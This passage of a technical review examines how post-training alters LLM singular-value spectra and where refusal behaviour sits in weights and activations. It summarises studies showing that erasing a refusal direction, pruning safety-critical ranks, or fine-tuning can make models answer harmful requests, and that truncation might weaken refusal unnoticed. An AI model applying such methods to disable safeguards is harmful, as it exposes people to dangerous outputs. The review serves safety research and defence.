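He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared four base models with two descendants each. One was instruction-tuned, and the other was a "reasoning" model that had learned to imitate the long worked solutions of a stronger model. They divided each singular value after training by the value of the same rank before it. For the top 90 percent of the values, the ratio was nearly constant within each type of matrix:

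| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all matrices | Reasoning, all except attention output | Reasoning, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The standard deviation of the ratios was always below 0.02. Between two separately pretrained Qwen models of the same shape, it reached 0.17.

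Uniform scaling does not change the ranking of the directions, so truncating to a given rank removes the same ones. It also seems to have little effect on the model's performance. When He and Cao replaced the singular values of the smallest instruction-tuned model with 0.9 times the base model's values, its accuracy rose from 85.1 to 85.6 percent on GSM8K but fell from 30.4 to 26.0 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Weight decay could produce such shrinkage without teaching the model anything, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, slightly below 1, at each training step.

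The ratios varied much more in the tail. The same absolute change has a larger relative effect on a small value. Adding 0.01 to a singular value of 5 increases it by 0.2 percent, but adding it to a value of 0.02 increases it by 50 percent. The larger variation therefore isn't evidence that training stored more in the tail.

In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on Commonsense170K, a collection of commonsense questions. The largest singular values grew and the rest stayed almost the same. The paper shows this only in charts for randomly selected layers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

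### Changes in the directions

He and Cao also found that the input and output directions of each matrix had rotated in nearly the same way. They consider this coordinated rotation the core of post-training. To test its importance, they restored the base model's directions on one side of each attention matrix and left the other side as trained. The models then produced only gibberish. When they applied the trained side's rotation to the restored side as well, the smallest instruction-tuned model scored 84.5 percent on GSM8K, close to the 85.1 it scored before these changes.

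Near-ties between singular values could explain much of this coordinated rotation. If a matrix has singular values of 5.00 and 4.99, rotating both the input and output directions of that pair by 30 degrees changes the matrix by only 0.005 in spectral norm. Rotating the input directions alone changes it by about 2.6, roughly 500 times as much. Any small change to a matrix with closely spaced singular values should therefore produce coordinated rotation, because a large rotation of one side alone requires a large update.

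On this reading, the gibberish shows that input and output directions have to stay paired, but not that the rotation stores what training taught. Restoring the base directions on both sides would be a better test. Yu and colleagues did this in BERT, as described earlier, and the fine-tuned performance hardly changed.

Si and colleagues compared each trained direction with the base direction of the same rank. The top directions were nearly perpendicular to the base ones, while the lower directions remained closely aligned. The lower directions have gains that are closer together, so they mix more easily, and an update spread evenly across the spectrum should have disturbed them more. The result suggests that this update was concentrated at the top. However, comparing directions by rank can mislead. If the two largest gains are 10 and 9.9 and training raises the second to 10.1, the two directions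 swap ranks. Each is then perpendicular to the old direction of the same rank, although neither has turned.

### New directions under LoRA

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by comparing each trained output direction with every output direction of the base matrix. They call a trained direction yⱼ an "intruder dimension" if

maximum over i of cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

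where the xᵢ are the base directions and ε is a chosen similarity threshold. An intruder resembles no single base direction, although it can still be a mixture of many.

The intruder counts cover the top ten directions of each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B models trained on math or code, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. LoRA at rank 2,048 produced none on math, so the intruders seem to result from the low rank of the update.

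The detection threshold for a random matrix suggests why. Take the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the section on perturbation theory, whose bulk ends at 2.56 and whose threshold is 1.28, and add an update with a Frobenius norm of 8. If the update is spread evenly over 4 directions unrelated to the matrix, each has a gain of 4 and appears as an outlier at about 4.4. If it is spread over 400 directions, each has a gain of 0.4, and none leaves the bulk. Full fine-tuning did spread its updates widely. In RoBERTa, whose attention matrices have 768 directions, the effective rank of ΔW was consistently above 400. (Effective rank is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same spread, as measured by entropy.)

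Intruders hold part of what the model learned, but their singular values are often larger than the task requires. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its singular value. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math at rank 256, this lowered task accuracy by only 0.1 percent and reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to general text prediction. At rank 16, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 15 percent, probably because each direction carries more of the task when fewer are available.

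### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. This method left 36 to 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The top singular directions also rotated much less than under supervised fine-tuning, and the singular values barely changed. Two models derived from Qwen3-14B, one trained with each method, had reached similar math performance, so the difference was not simply that reinforcement learning had taught less.

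The paper attributes this to the small size of the updates. Each training step keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before, which limits how far the weights can move. By Weyl's inequality and Wedin's theorem, a small update can't move the top singular values and directions far. These bounds hold wherever the update lies in the spectrum, so they don't show that it falls in the tail.

Zhu and colleagues also examined individual weights. They truncated each weight matrix to a low rank and called the largest entries of the truncated matrix the "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and initially small weights more often.

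Rounding could produce some of this pattern. The models store each weight in a 16-bit format, so a stored weight changes only if it moves by at least about 0.2 percent of its size. At the learning rate of one millionth that Zhu and colleagues used, a weight of 0.02 needs about 40 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, and a weight of 0.2 needs about 400. At a higher learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights did change. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes a real preference more visible, because the training software keeps its running averages at higher precision.

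Training only some of the weights gives more direct evidence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on math problems averaged 57.4 percent on four tests when all its weights could change, 53.8 percent when only the principal half could, and 55.4 percent when only the other half could. The 1.6-point gap between the two halves is modest.

The result may extend to safety training. Zhu and colleagues found equally small rotations in a Llama model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers use to make models more helpful and safer. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies and does not require it to generate new replies during training, so small rotations are not specific to reinforcement learning.

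*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the effective rank of the final activations, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered it. DPO therefore resembles reinforcement learning in its effect on the weights, but supervised fine-tuning in its effect on the activations. A small change in the weight spectrum does not predict how the activations will change.

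### Why the studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure change differently. One found that full fine-tuning nearly replaced the top directions, while another found that it introduced almost no new ones. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning mostly reordered the existing directions, because only the first study compared directions by rank.

The training method and learning rate also affect how many intruder dimensions appear. LoRA concentrates an update in a few directions, and a higher learning rate usually makes the update larger. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA produced more intruders at higher learning rates. In LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of directions across the spectrum with low similarity to the pretrained ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between code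 and ordinary text, but the fully fine-tuned code model was also trained at five times the learning rate of the math model.

A study can miss an effect if it leaves out the matrix where the effect occurs. He and Cao found mild scaling in reasoning models in every matrix they examined except the attention-output matrix, which Si and colleagues did not plot. Training data may also matter, since a narrow set of commonsense questions could strengthen a few directions more than broad instruction data does.

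He and Cao also examined three models trained with reinforcement learning and found the same scaling and coordinated rotation, in an even more regular form. They conclude that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have essentially identical effects on the weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues conclude that the effects are fundamentally different. This disagreement is mostly about interpretation. The measurements are compatible, because a smaller update should produce a more regular pattern.

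None of these findings establishes that post-training changes are concentrated in the tail, because an update can avoid the top tenth of the directions and still lie mostly in the middle. Even an update spread evenly across all directions of a square matrix would have only 1 percent of its energy in the block that connects the top tenth of the input directions to the top tenth of the output directions, and 81 percent in the block that involves neither.

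### Small models trained on exact arithmetic

The ranking of directions within a single matrix may also be a poor guide to their importance. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers, with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, to compute x + y, x × y and x² + y² modulo 97. The models first memorized the training examples and only much later learned to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. All eventually averaged more than 97 percent on new examples. Here ΔW is the total change from the model's random starting weights, not a fine-tuning update.

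Xu flattened the network's weights at each checkpoint into one vector and found the main directions in which that vector moved during training. Two to six directions were enough to rebuild a model with 95 percent of the final accuracy. Truncating ΔW separately in each matrix worked far worse. At rank 50, the truncated updates kept about 88 percent of their spectral energy, but accuracy was about 1 percent, no better than guessing. Accuracy began to recover only with 80 to 100 components per matrix, out of 128 in the smaller models. Only the output layers could be truncated without much loss of accuracy.

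Xu calls this a contrast between a globally low-rank solution and locally full-rank matrices, but the two are compatible. Suppose training adds t to every diagonal entry of a 128 × 128 matrix, with t rising steadily from 0 to 1. The path is a straight line, so one direction describes it completely, yet the update has 128 equal singular values. Any straight path has a single direction, however complicated its endpoint, so a low-dimensional path is weak evidence of how simple the learned solution is. It doesn't compress the model either, because each direction is a vector with one entry per weight.

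How badly truncation failed depended strongly on weight decay. At rank 64, models trained with the weakest decay scored 67 to 87 percent, while those trained with the strongest scored 3 to 8 percent. The singular values of ΔW had almost the same distribution in both cases. Two updates with nearly identical spectra can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on their weaker directions.

### How a weak component can be essential

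A later matrix can amplify what an earlier one transmits weakly. Suppose the first of two matrices is diag(5, 0.1) and the second is diag(0.1, 20), so their product is diag(0.5, 2). The second component holds only 0.04 percent of the first matrix's spectral energy but 94 percent of the product's. Truncating the first matrix to rank 1 would remove that component. The loss can't be predicted from the first matrix's singular values alone, because the amplification happens in the second matrix.

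Tasks with exact answers can also depend on small differences between scores. Networks trained on modular addition often represent numbers as waves. Suppose the correct answer modulo 97 is 40, and the model scores each answer a with cos(2π(a − 40)/97). The correct answer gets a score of 1, but 41 gets 0.998, so a small error can reverse their order. Adding a second wave with 30 times the frequency and a tenth of the amplitude raises the lead over 41 to about 0.14. The second wave has 1 percent of the energy of the first, but removing it would make the model much more likely to confuse 40 and 41.

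Errors also accumulate when truncation affects every matrix. If a signal passes through eight matrices in turn and each preserves 88 percent of its energy, only about 36 percent remains.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Predicting text rarely requires a calculation as exact as modular arithmetic, and a pretrained model has many other abilities to draw on. Refusal may depend less on precise coordination, but the small models show that a behavior can be lost even when most of the energy is preserved.

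### From where training writes to where a behavior is stored

Even an exact measurement of where a weight change lies in the spectrum can mislead readers about which part of the change produced a new behavior. If training only shrank a matrix W by 10 percent, the change ΔW would be −0.1W. Its strongest directions would be those of W, so nearly any energy-based measure would place it at the top of the spectrum, even though the shrinkage need not have taught the model anything. When an update includes such shrinkage, a much smaller part of it could be responsible for a new behavior.

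A behavior can also depend on weights that training never changed, as it did in the image classifier with frozen layers. For example, a pretrained model might already be able to recognize dangerous requests, and safety training might only connect that ability to refusal. Truncation could then disable refusal by damaging either the ability or the connection.

A behavior also does not need its own singular directions. Xu damaged one arithmetic task at a time by using that task's gradients to choose ten directions and removing them from the network's combined weights. Addition accuracy fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while the other two tasks stayed within 1 percent of their original accuracy. The tasks were therefore separable in the combined weights, although in the truncation tests no low-rank part of the individual matrices preserved them.

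The location of an update in the spectrum can help predict whether a behavior will survive truncation. A behavior that depends on a strong LoRA intruder should survive until truncation reaches the top of the spectrum, as long as the pretrained parts it relies on also survive. A behavior spread over many small changes lacks this protection but isn't necessarily fragile. In a square random matrix, removing the weakest tenth of the singular values barely affects a component hidden in the bulk. The loss could be much larger if the behavior depends on precise coordination across many layers, as in the arithmetic models. The same refusal behavior might therefore tolerate compression better after low-rank LoRA training than after reinforcement learning. An experimenter could test this by training copies of one base model with each method until they refuse equally often, then truncating both and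 comparing their refusals at equal perplexity.

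## Refusal and the safety-training update

Researchers first located refusal in activations, not in weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each model that largely controls refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations made the model answer many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

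Erasing the direction led Qwen 72B to comply with 78 percent of the harmful requests in a benchmark, but Llama-2 70B with only 4 percent. Both models had their default system prompts in place.

### From one direction to a cone

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that refusal has more than one dimension. They searched for refusal cones in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every direction formed by adding a few perpendicular basis directions with non-negative weights, and in a refusal cone, all of these directions influence refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

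Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because erasing one in an early layer may weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that can each be erased without changing the others anywhere in the network. They found several, and intervening on them together had a larger effect than intervening on one. However, they optimized all the directions for the same target replies, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

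Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories, from requests for help with a crime to questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. But adding any of these directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones in similar proportions. After they erased the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests it should decline in the categories unrelated to safety. The unmodified model refused 50 percent, because they had built the test set that way.

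Refusal shares some of this space with other behaviors. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* studied refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing one behavior usually changed the others, especially when their subspaces overlapped more, but the effects were not symmetric. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a link between refusal and insecure code. It measured how activations differ between a base model and its instruction-tuned version on several kinds of text. The direction that was most similar between insecure code and toxic answers was also the most opposed between insecure code and refusals.

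### Why refusal takes up so few dimensions

The low dimension may come from the training examples. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters and focused on the first word of each refusal. If every example teaches the model to begin with the same token, every example pushes the final activation toward that token's row in the unembedding. Write the target tokens as a matrix with one row per example and a single 1 in each row. The stable rank of this matrix is then

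stable rank = 1 / (share of examples that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with "Sorry" and 4 if they are spread evenly over four openings. Labunets found that more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the gradients and the resulting activation changes, and that refusal was then harder to disable by erasing one direction. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that the low dimension results partly from repetitive training data.

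Refusals in larger models are repetitive too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for normal instructions accounted for about 1 percent of replies. They call such refusals "outlier modes", but the term describes the model's output distribution, not its singular values.

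Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient that different target replies produce on the unembedding. A fixed refusal produced a gradient of 58.6 and an unrelated fixed sentence produced one of 54.4, while natural replies tailored to each request produced one of only 7.3. The large gradient therefore came mainly from using a fixed reply, not from the subject of safety. Models that learned natural replies also kept more of their safety training during later fine-tuning, although they still lost much of it. In Mistral-7B, the share of harmful answers rose from 11 to 70 percent with natural replies and from 24 to 87 percent with fixed refusals.

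### From an activation direction to a weight spectrum

A low-dimensional refusal signal can still lie anywhere in the singular value spectrum of a weight matrix. Many matrices add their output to the same running activation, and each can move that activation along the refusal direction r through singular directions with large singular values, small ones, or both.

The measurement that would connect the two spaces needs the matrix, the refusal direction and the activations together. Let r be a unit vector and let Δx be the average activation entering the matrix on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The contribution of a group of singular directions to the refusal signal is then

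sum over i in the group of σᵢ × (uᵢ·r) × (vᵢ·Δx)

Summing this over all i gives the total difference the matrix produces along r. For example, if the matrix is diag(10, 0.5), the refusal direction r is halfway between the two axes, and Δx = (0.1, 6), then the matrix turns Δx into (1, 3). The weak direction therefore supplies three quarters of the refusal signal. Simpler measures would be misleading here, because the refusal direction overlaps equally with both output directions, and 99.8 percent of the matrix's energy along r comes from the strong one.

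A researcher could compute this sum for each tenth of the spectrum in every matrix that feeds the layer, then compare the results with those for random directions. They would still need to check the results by truncation, because later layers can amplify a loss or compensate for it.

Two studies have made simpler comparisons between weights and refusal directions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examined QwQ-32B. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer writes along one column of the down-projection matrix. The average absolute cosine between these columns and the refusal direction was 0.012, compared with 0.011 for random vectors in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. Among 30,000 neurons associated with the model remarking that it is being tested, 111 were strongly aligned with refusal. Some individual neurons therefore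 write along the refusal direction, but a column generally mixes many of the matrix's singular directions, so this result doesn't show where refusal lies in the singular value spectrum.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared refusal directions with the updates from fine-tuning runs that had damaged refusal. The updates were 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along the refusal direction as along a random vector. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction accounts for an average of 0.02 percent of an update's energy. An update can therefore be clearly stronger along the refusal direction than along a random one and still have nearly all its energy in other directions.

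### Ranks chosen by their effect on safety data

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of how much of a model's weights its safety depends on. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, they identified about 2.5 percent of ranks and, in a separate analysis, about 3 percent of individual weights as critical for safety. Removing such ranks or weights raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from zero to more than 90 percent, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks changed little.

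Wei and colleagues ranked directions by how much they contributed to a layer's outputs on refusals of harmful requests, and separated them from directions important for ordinary instructions. The ranking therefore depends on the activations as well as the weights, and these ranks are neither the smallest nor the largest 2.5 percent of the singular values. Each "rank" is one output direction together with everything the matrix sends there, which can draw on many singular directions with very different gains.

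For a matrix of rank 4,096, 2.5 percent is about 100 ranks. If these ranks had no special relationship to the singular directions, the lowest tenth of the spectrum would contain about a tenth of their squared length. The study is evidence that a targeted change can damage refusal while sparing other abilities, so version (c) of the hypothesis is at least possible. The study doesn't show that truncation makes such a change.

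In *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, Gu, Wang and Mao (2025) came closer to studying the ordinary spectrum. They scored each singular vector by its importance for safety minus its importance for other tasks, and started LoRA safety training from the highest-scoring ones. This improved general performance compared with existing safety-training methods. Plotting such scores against the singular values would test fairly directly whether safety-critical directions cluster in the tail.

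### Safety at the top of the update

The studies above examine the finished weights, while several other papers report that a few directions dominate the safety-training update, ΔW, or the gradients that produce it. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradient from a single refusal example in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was concentrated in a few directions, and that different safety examples largely shared them. This overlap is more informative than the concentration, because the gradient from one short example has low rank whatever its subject, since each token adds at most one to the rank.

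In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on 65,600 examples from a preference dataset, then added only the strongest directions of each matrix's update, ΔW, back to the base weights. Six directions per matrix were enough to bring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. Six directions are about 0.15 percent of the total in a matrix of rank 4,096.

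At least for this model and this kind of training, this is strong evidence against version (b), that the behavior lies mostly in the tail of ΔW. However, the criterion counted only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also satisfy it.

Perin and colleagues then asked how later fine-tuning weakens safety. Their measure is the share of an update's size that lies in the output directions of its top k components:

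R_align = ‖Proj(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖Proj(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

Here ΔW_align is the safety-training update, ΔW_ft is the later fine-tuning update, and Proj keeps only the part of an update along those top output directions. Across four versions of the model fine-tuned on grade-school math, R_ft was always lower than R_align. Models with a higher ratio of R_ft to R_align lost less safety, especially when k was small.

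The fall in the ratio does not by itself show that fine-tuning weakened the safety directions. Suppose ΔW_align has size 1 and its part in the top directions has size 0.5. A later update of size 1 that is perpendicular to ΔW_align and avoids those directions leaves the numerator at 0.5 but raises the denominator to about 1.41. The ratio falls to about 0.71 of its starting value, even though the safety directions haven't changed. Comparing the result with random updates of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

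Strengthening the directions gives better evidence. Perin and colleagues added 1.25 times the top six components to the trained model, which made them 2.25 times as strong, and then fine-tuned it on different datasets:

| Later fine-tuning data | Attack success rate without strengthening | With strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
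| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |
| Identity Shifting (unconditional obedience) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 37.1 to 36.5 percent, and helpfulness after training on Dolly rose slightly. The top six directions therefore had a large effect on refusal without much loss in these other abilities.

### A safety vector filtered through activations

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also describe a low-rank safety subspace, but they took its directions from the top of an activation spectrum, not from the spectrum of ΔW. Their "safety vector" is the weight difference between a safe model and a copy that has lost its safeguards. To choose which part of this vector to keep, they decomposed the safe model's layer outputs on 128 harmful requests and its refusals of them.

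They set the number of directions separately for each layer. If pᵢ is the share of the output energy in direction i, the entropy of the first r directions is

H(r) = −sum over i ≤ r of pᵢ ln pᵢ

They kept the smallest r for which H(r) exceeded a chosen share of the total. This rule gives weak directions more weight than an energy cutoff does. With energy shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first direction holds 70 percent of the energy but contributes only 31 percent of the entropy, and the first two together contribute 71 percent.

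Zhou and colleagues added the selected part of the safety vector to models that had lost much of their refusal behavior during fine-tuning on news classification. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 4 to 100 percent, while its classification accuracy fell from 86 to 85 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 9 to 100 percent with no loss of accuracy. With a comparison method that added the whole safety vector, Llama refused 51 percent of the harmful requests and its classification accuracy was 69 percent.

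The whole vector evidently contained changes that interfered with both abilities, and the activations helped identify the useful part. This supports the view that refusal is low-rank. It would support the view that refusal lies in the top singular directions of ΔW only if the directions chosen from the activations were also the ones with the largest singular values.

Other kinds of training may store safety behavior in different parts of the spectrum. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) analyzed updates from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It found that the reasoning gain came mostly from each update's strongest direction, and it proposes that the many weaker directions are responsible for safety and robustness. This would resemble version (b), but a regular pattern of small singular values is weak evidence of what those directions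 do. Counting refusals with only the strongest direction restored, and then with only the others restored, would test the proposal.

### Which matrices carry refusal

An update has a separate spectrum in every matrix, so it also matters which matrices contain the relevant change. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe model of the same shape. They did this with two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. They tested the resulting hybrids on requests that the safe model refused and the less safe model answered, so copying every weight would give a refusal rate of 100 percent.

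Feed-forward weights transferred much more refusal than attention weights in both pairs. In the largest test, which used 100 harmful requests and the Qwen-based pair, a hybrid with the safe model's feed-forward weights refused 61 requests, and one with its attention weights refused 8. The remaining refusals required both sets of weights or other weights that neither hybrid included. Feed-forward matrices hold about seven times as many weights as attention matrices in this architecture, so the result does not show that an individual feed-forward weight matters more than an attention weight.

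Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added the most useful remaining block at each step. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two model pairs and three benchmarks. This is fairly consistent evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, but the block alone had a modest effect. It produced 13 refusals in the 100-request test, compared with 11 for the next-best block, and at most 2 out of 30 in the Llama-based pair. The second half of the Qwen-based network also transferred more refusal than the first half (44 compared with 24), although layers 8 to 11 are in the first half.

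As Zong and colleagues added blocks in the 100-request test, refusals rose from 13 to 64 with six blocks, then fell to 61 with all seven, so the blocks' effects were not simply additive. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, reaching 33 out of 100 with all the feed-forward weights, so the same weights were responsible for much of both kinds of refusal. A truncation experiment that treats every layer alike could miss these interactions between blocks.

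### The case against a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether the top singular directions of ΔW are specific to safety. They used five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and three Qwen-2.5 models with roughly 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each, they computed the alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the developer's aligned model. They also made a narrower safety update by training the base model only on safe answers.

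They then fine-tuned the models further, once on 20,000 math problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-answer pairs. If the top of the alignment update were a safety subspace, the harmful update should differ from the math update there. To check, they projected both updates onto the top output directions of the alignment update and measured how much energy remained. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 99 percent of the rank and used two controls:

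- A random selection of the alignment update's own singular directions, which tests whether the strongest ones are special.
- The top directions of a random matrix of the same size, which tests whether the alignment update matters at all.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that keeping a quarter of the directions kept about a quarter of the update's energy, whichever directions they chose and whether the update was useful or harmful. But keeping the part of the math update in the top alignment directions improved math more than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping the corresponding part of the harmful update made the model more harmful. They conclude that these directions strengthen learning whatever its content.

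They also tested updates from a mixture of 80 percent math and 20 percent harmful examples. The table shows results for three Qwen-2.5 models when they kept half the directions. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, where higher means more harmful.

| Model | Before | Top directions | Random selection | Random matrix | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
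| 1.5B | 0.47 / 1.55 | 0.55 / 1.80 | 0.53 / 1.63 | 0.52 / 1.68 | 0.60 / 2.16 |
| 3B | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.65 / 1.69 | 0.64 / 1.62 | 0.64 / 1.57 | 0.73 / 1.99 |
| 7B | 0.74 / 1.30 | 0.75 / 1.60 | 0.76 / 1.46 | 0.75 / 1.48 | 0.81 / 1.96 |

In the smallest model, the top directions strengthened both kinds of learning. In the two larger models, they raised harmfulness by 0.12 more than the random-matrix directions did but hardly changed GSM8K accuracy. The top directions may therefore strengthen safety-relevant changes more than other changes, but the evidence is weak because GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and a one-point difference is within the sampling error.

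Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether they could filter out the harmful part of a mixed update by removing its component along the top alignment directions. This worked worse than removing random directions, because harmfulness fell about as fast but math accuracy fell faster.

They next compared the updates' own dominant subspaces, with no assumption about where safety lies. For two subspaces with perpendicular unit basis vectors in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap is

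overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / (dimension of the smaller subspace)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict. Alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so their updates might be expected to share the most directions. The strongest overlap was instead between the math and harmful updates. For models with the narrower safety training, it was between the math and safety updates. The weight-space results also held for a model that learned safety only through DPO.

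Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from math prompts. They take this as evidence against a separate safety subspace in activations too.

### Whether both findings can be true

The activation result may be compatible with the work on refusal directions, because the overlap measure can easily miss a single direction. If two activation subspaces have 100 dimensions each, sharing one additional direction raises their overlap by only 0.01. Ponkshe and colleagues also used the last token of the model's reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal just before the reply begins.

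In weight space, Perin and colleagues asked whether the top singular directions of ΔW are enough to produce refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether other kinds of training also use those directions. These are different questions, and the answer to both can be yes. Suppose safety training adds the component 3uvᵀ, where v is active on harmful requests and moving along u changes how the model begins its reply. Math training might add 2uwᵀ, where w is active on math problems. The first component is enough to produce refusal, but its output direction u is not specific to safety. Projecting either update onto u keeps its component in full.

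In this example, the first component is a safety component because of its input direction, v. The main projection test used only output directions, so it would not detect this kind of specificity.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, offer some evidence for it. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combines a task with a subject, to reflect the fact that "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety fine-tuning changed the feed-forward weights slightly. The change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, which lined up with the update's top directions. Jailbreaks worked by producing activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the change had little effect on them. Where possible, they ran similar tests on Llama models.

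They also found that the update lay mostly in the left null space of the earlier weights, the output directions in which those weights produce nothing. This links the top of ΔW to the bottom of W less closely than it may seem, because a matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs has at least three quarters of its output dimensions in the left null space. Even a random update would have about 75 percent of its energy there. An update in the left null space also need not end up in the tail of the finished matrix. A small component that shares an input or output direction with a strong one merges with it and survives truncation, as with the 3×3 matrix in the first section.

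Low similarity between an update and the earlier weights needs the same caution, because two small, unrelated sets of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found almost no similarity between the directions of a LoRA safety update and those of the original weights, and it interprets this as a separation between safety and general ability.

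The tests also differ in scale. Six directions are 0.15 percent of the rank in LLaMA-2-7B, while the smallest subspace in the projection test was 1 percent, or about 40 directions. Most of the comparisons used at least a quarter of the rank, or about a thousand directions, and a few safety-specific directions could have little effect on an average over that many.

Safety can therefore be in the top of ΔW even if no broad set of output directions there is specific to safety. The stronger claim, that no linear part of the weights is specific to safety, is hard to reconcile with the ranks Wei and colleagues found in Llama-2-chat. Removing those ranks disabled most refusals while largely sparing other abilities. Wei and colleagues identified them by comparing activations on two kinds of request, so such ranks could exist even if the strongest directions of the alignment update are general-purpose.

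If refusal depends mainly on strong singular directions that it shares with other abilities, truncating them would damage those abilities too, and a developer would probably notice the loss in perplexity or accuracy. If it also depends on weak directions that matter only for harmful requests, truncating those could weaken refusal while barely changing scores on ordinary benchmarks.

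## Dataset shortcuts in the tail of the fine-tuning update

In Perin and colleagues' experiment, six directions per matrix were enough to reproduce refusal, so refusal sits at the top of that fine-tuning update's spectrum. Sun and Troitskii report nearly the opposite for shortcuts, the misleading regularities that a model picks up from its training data.

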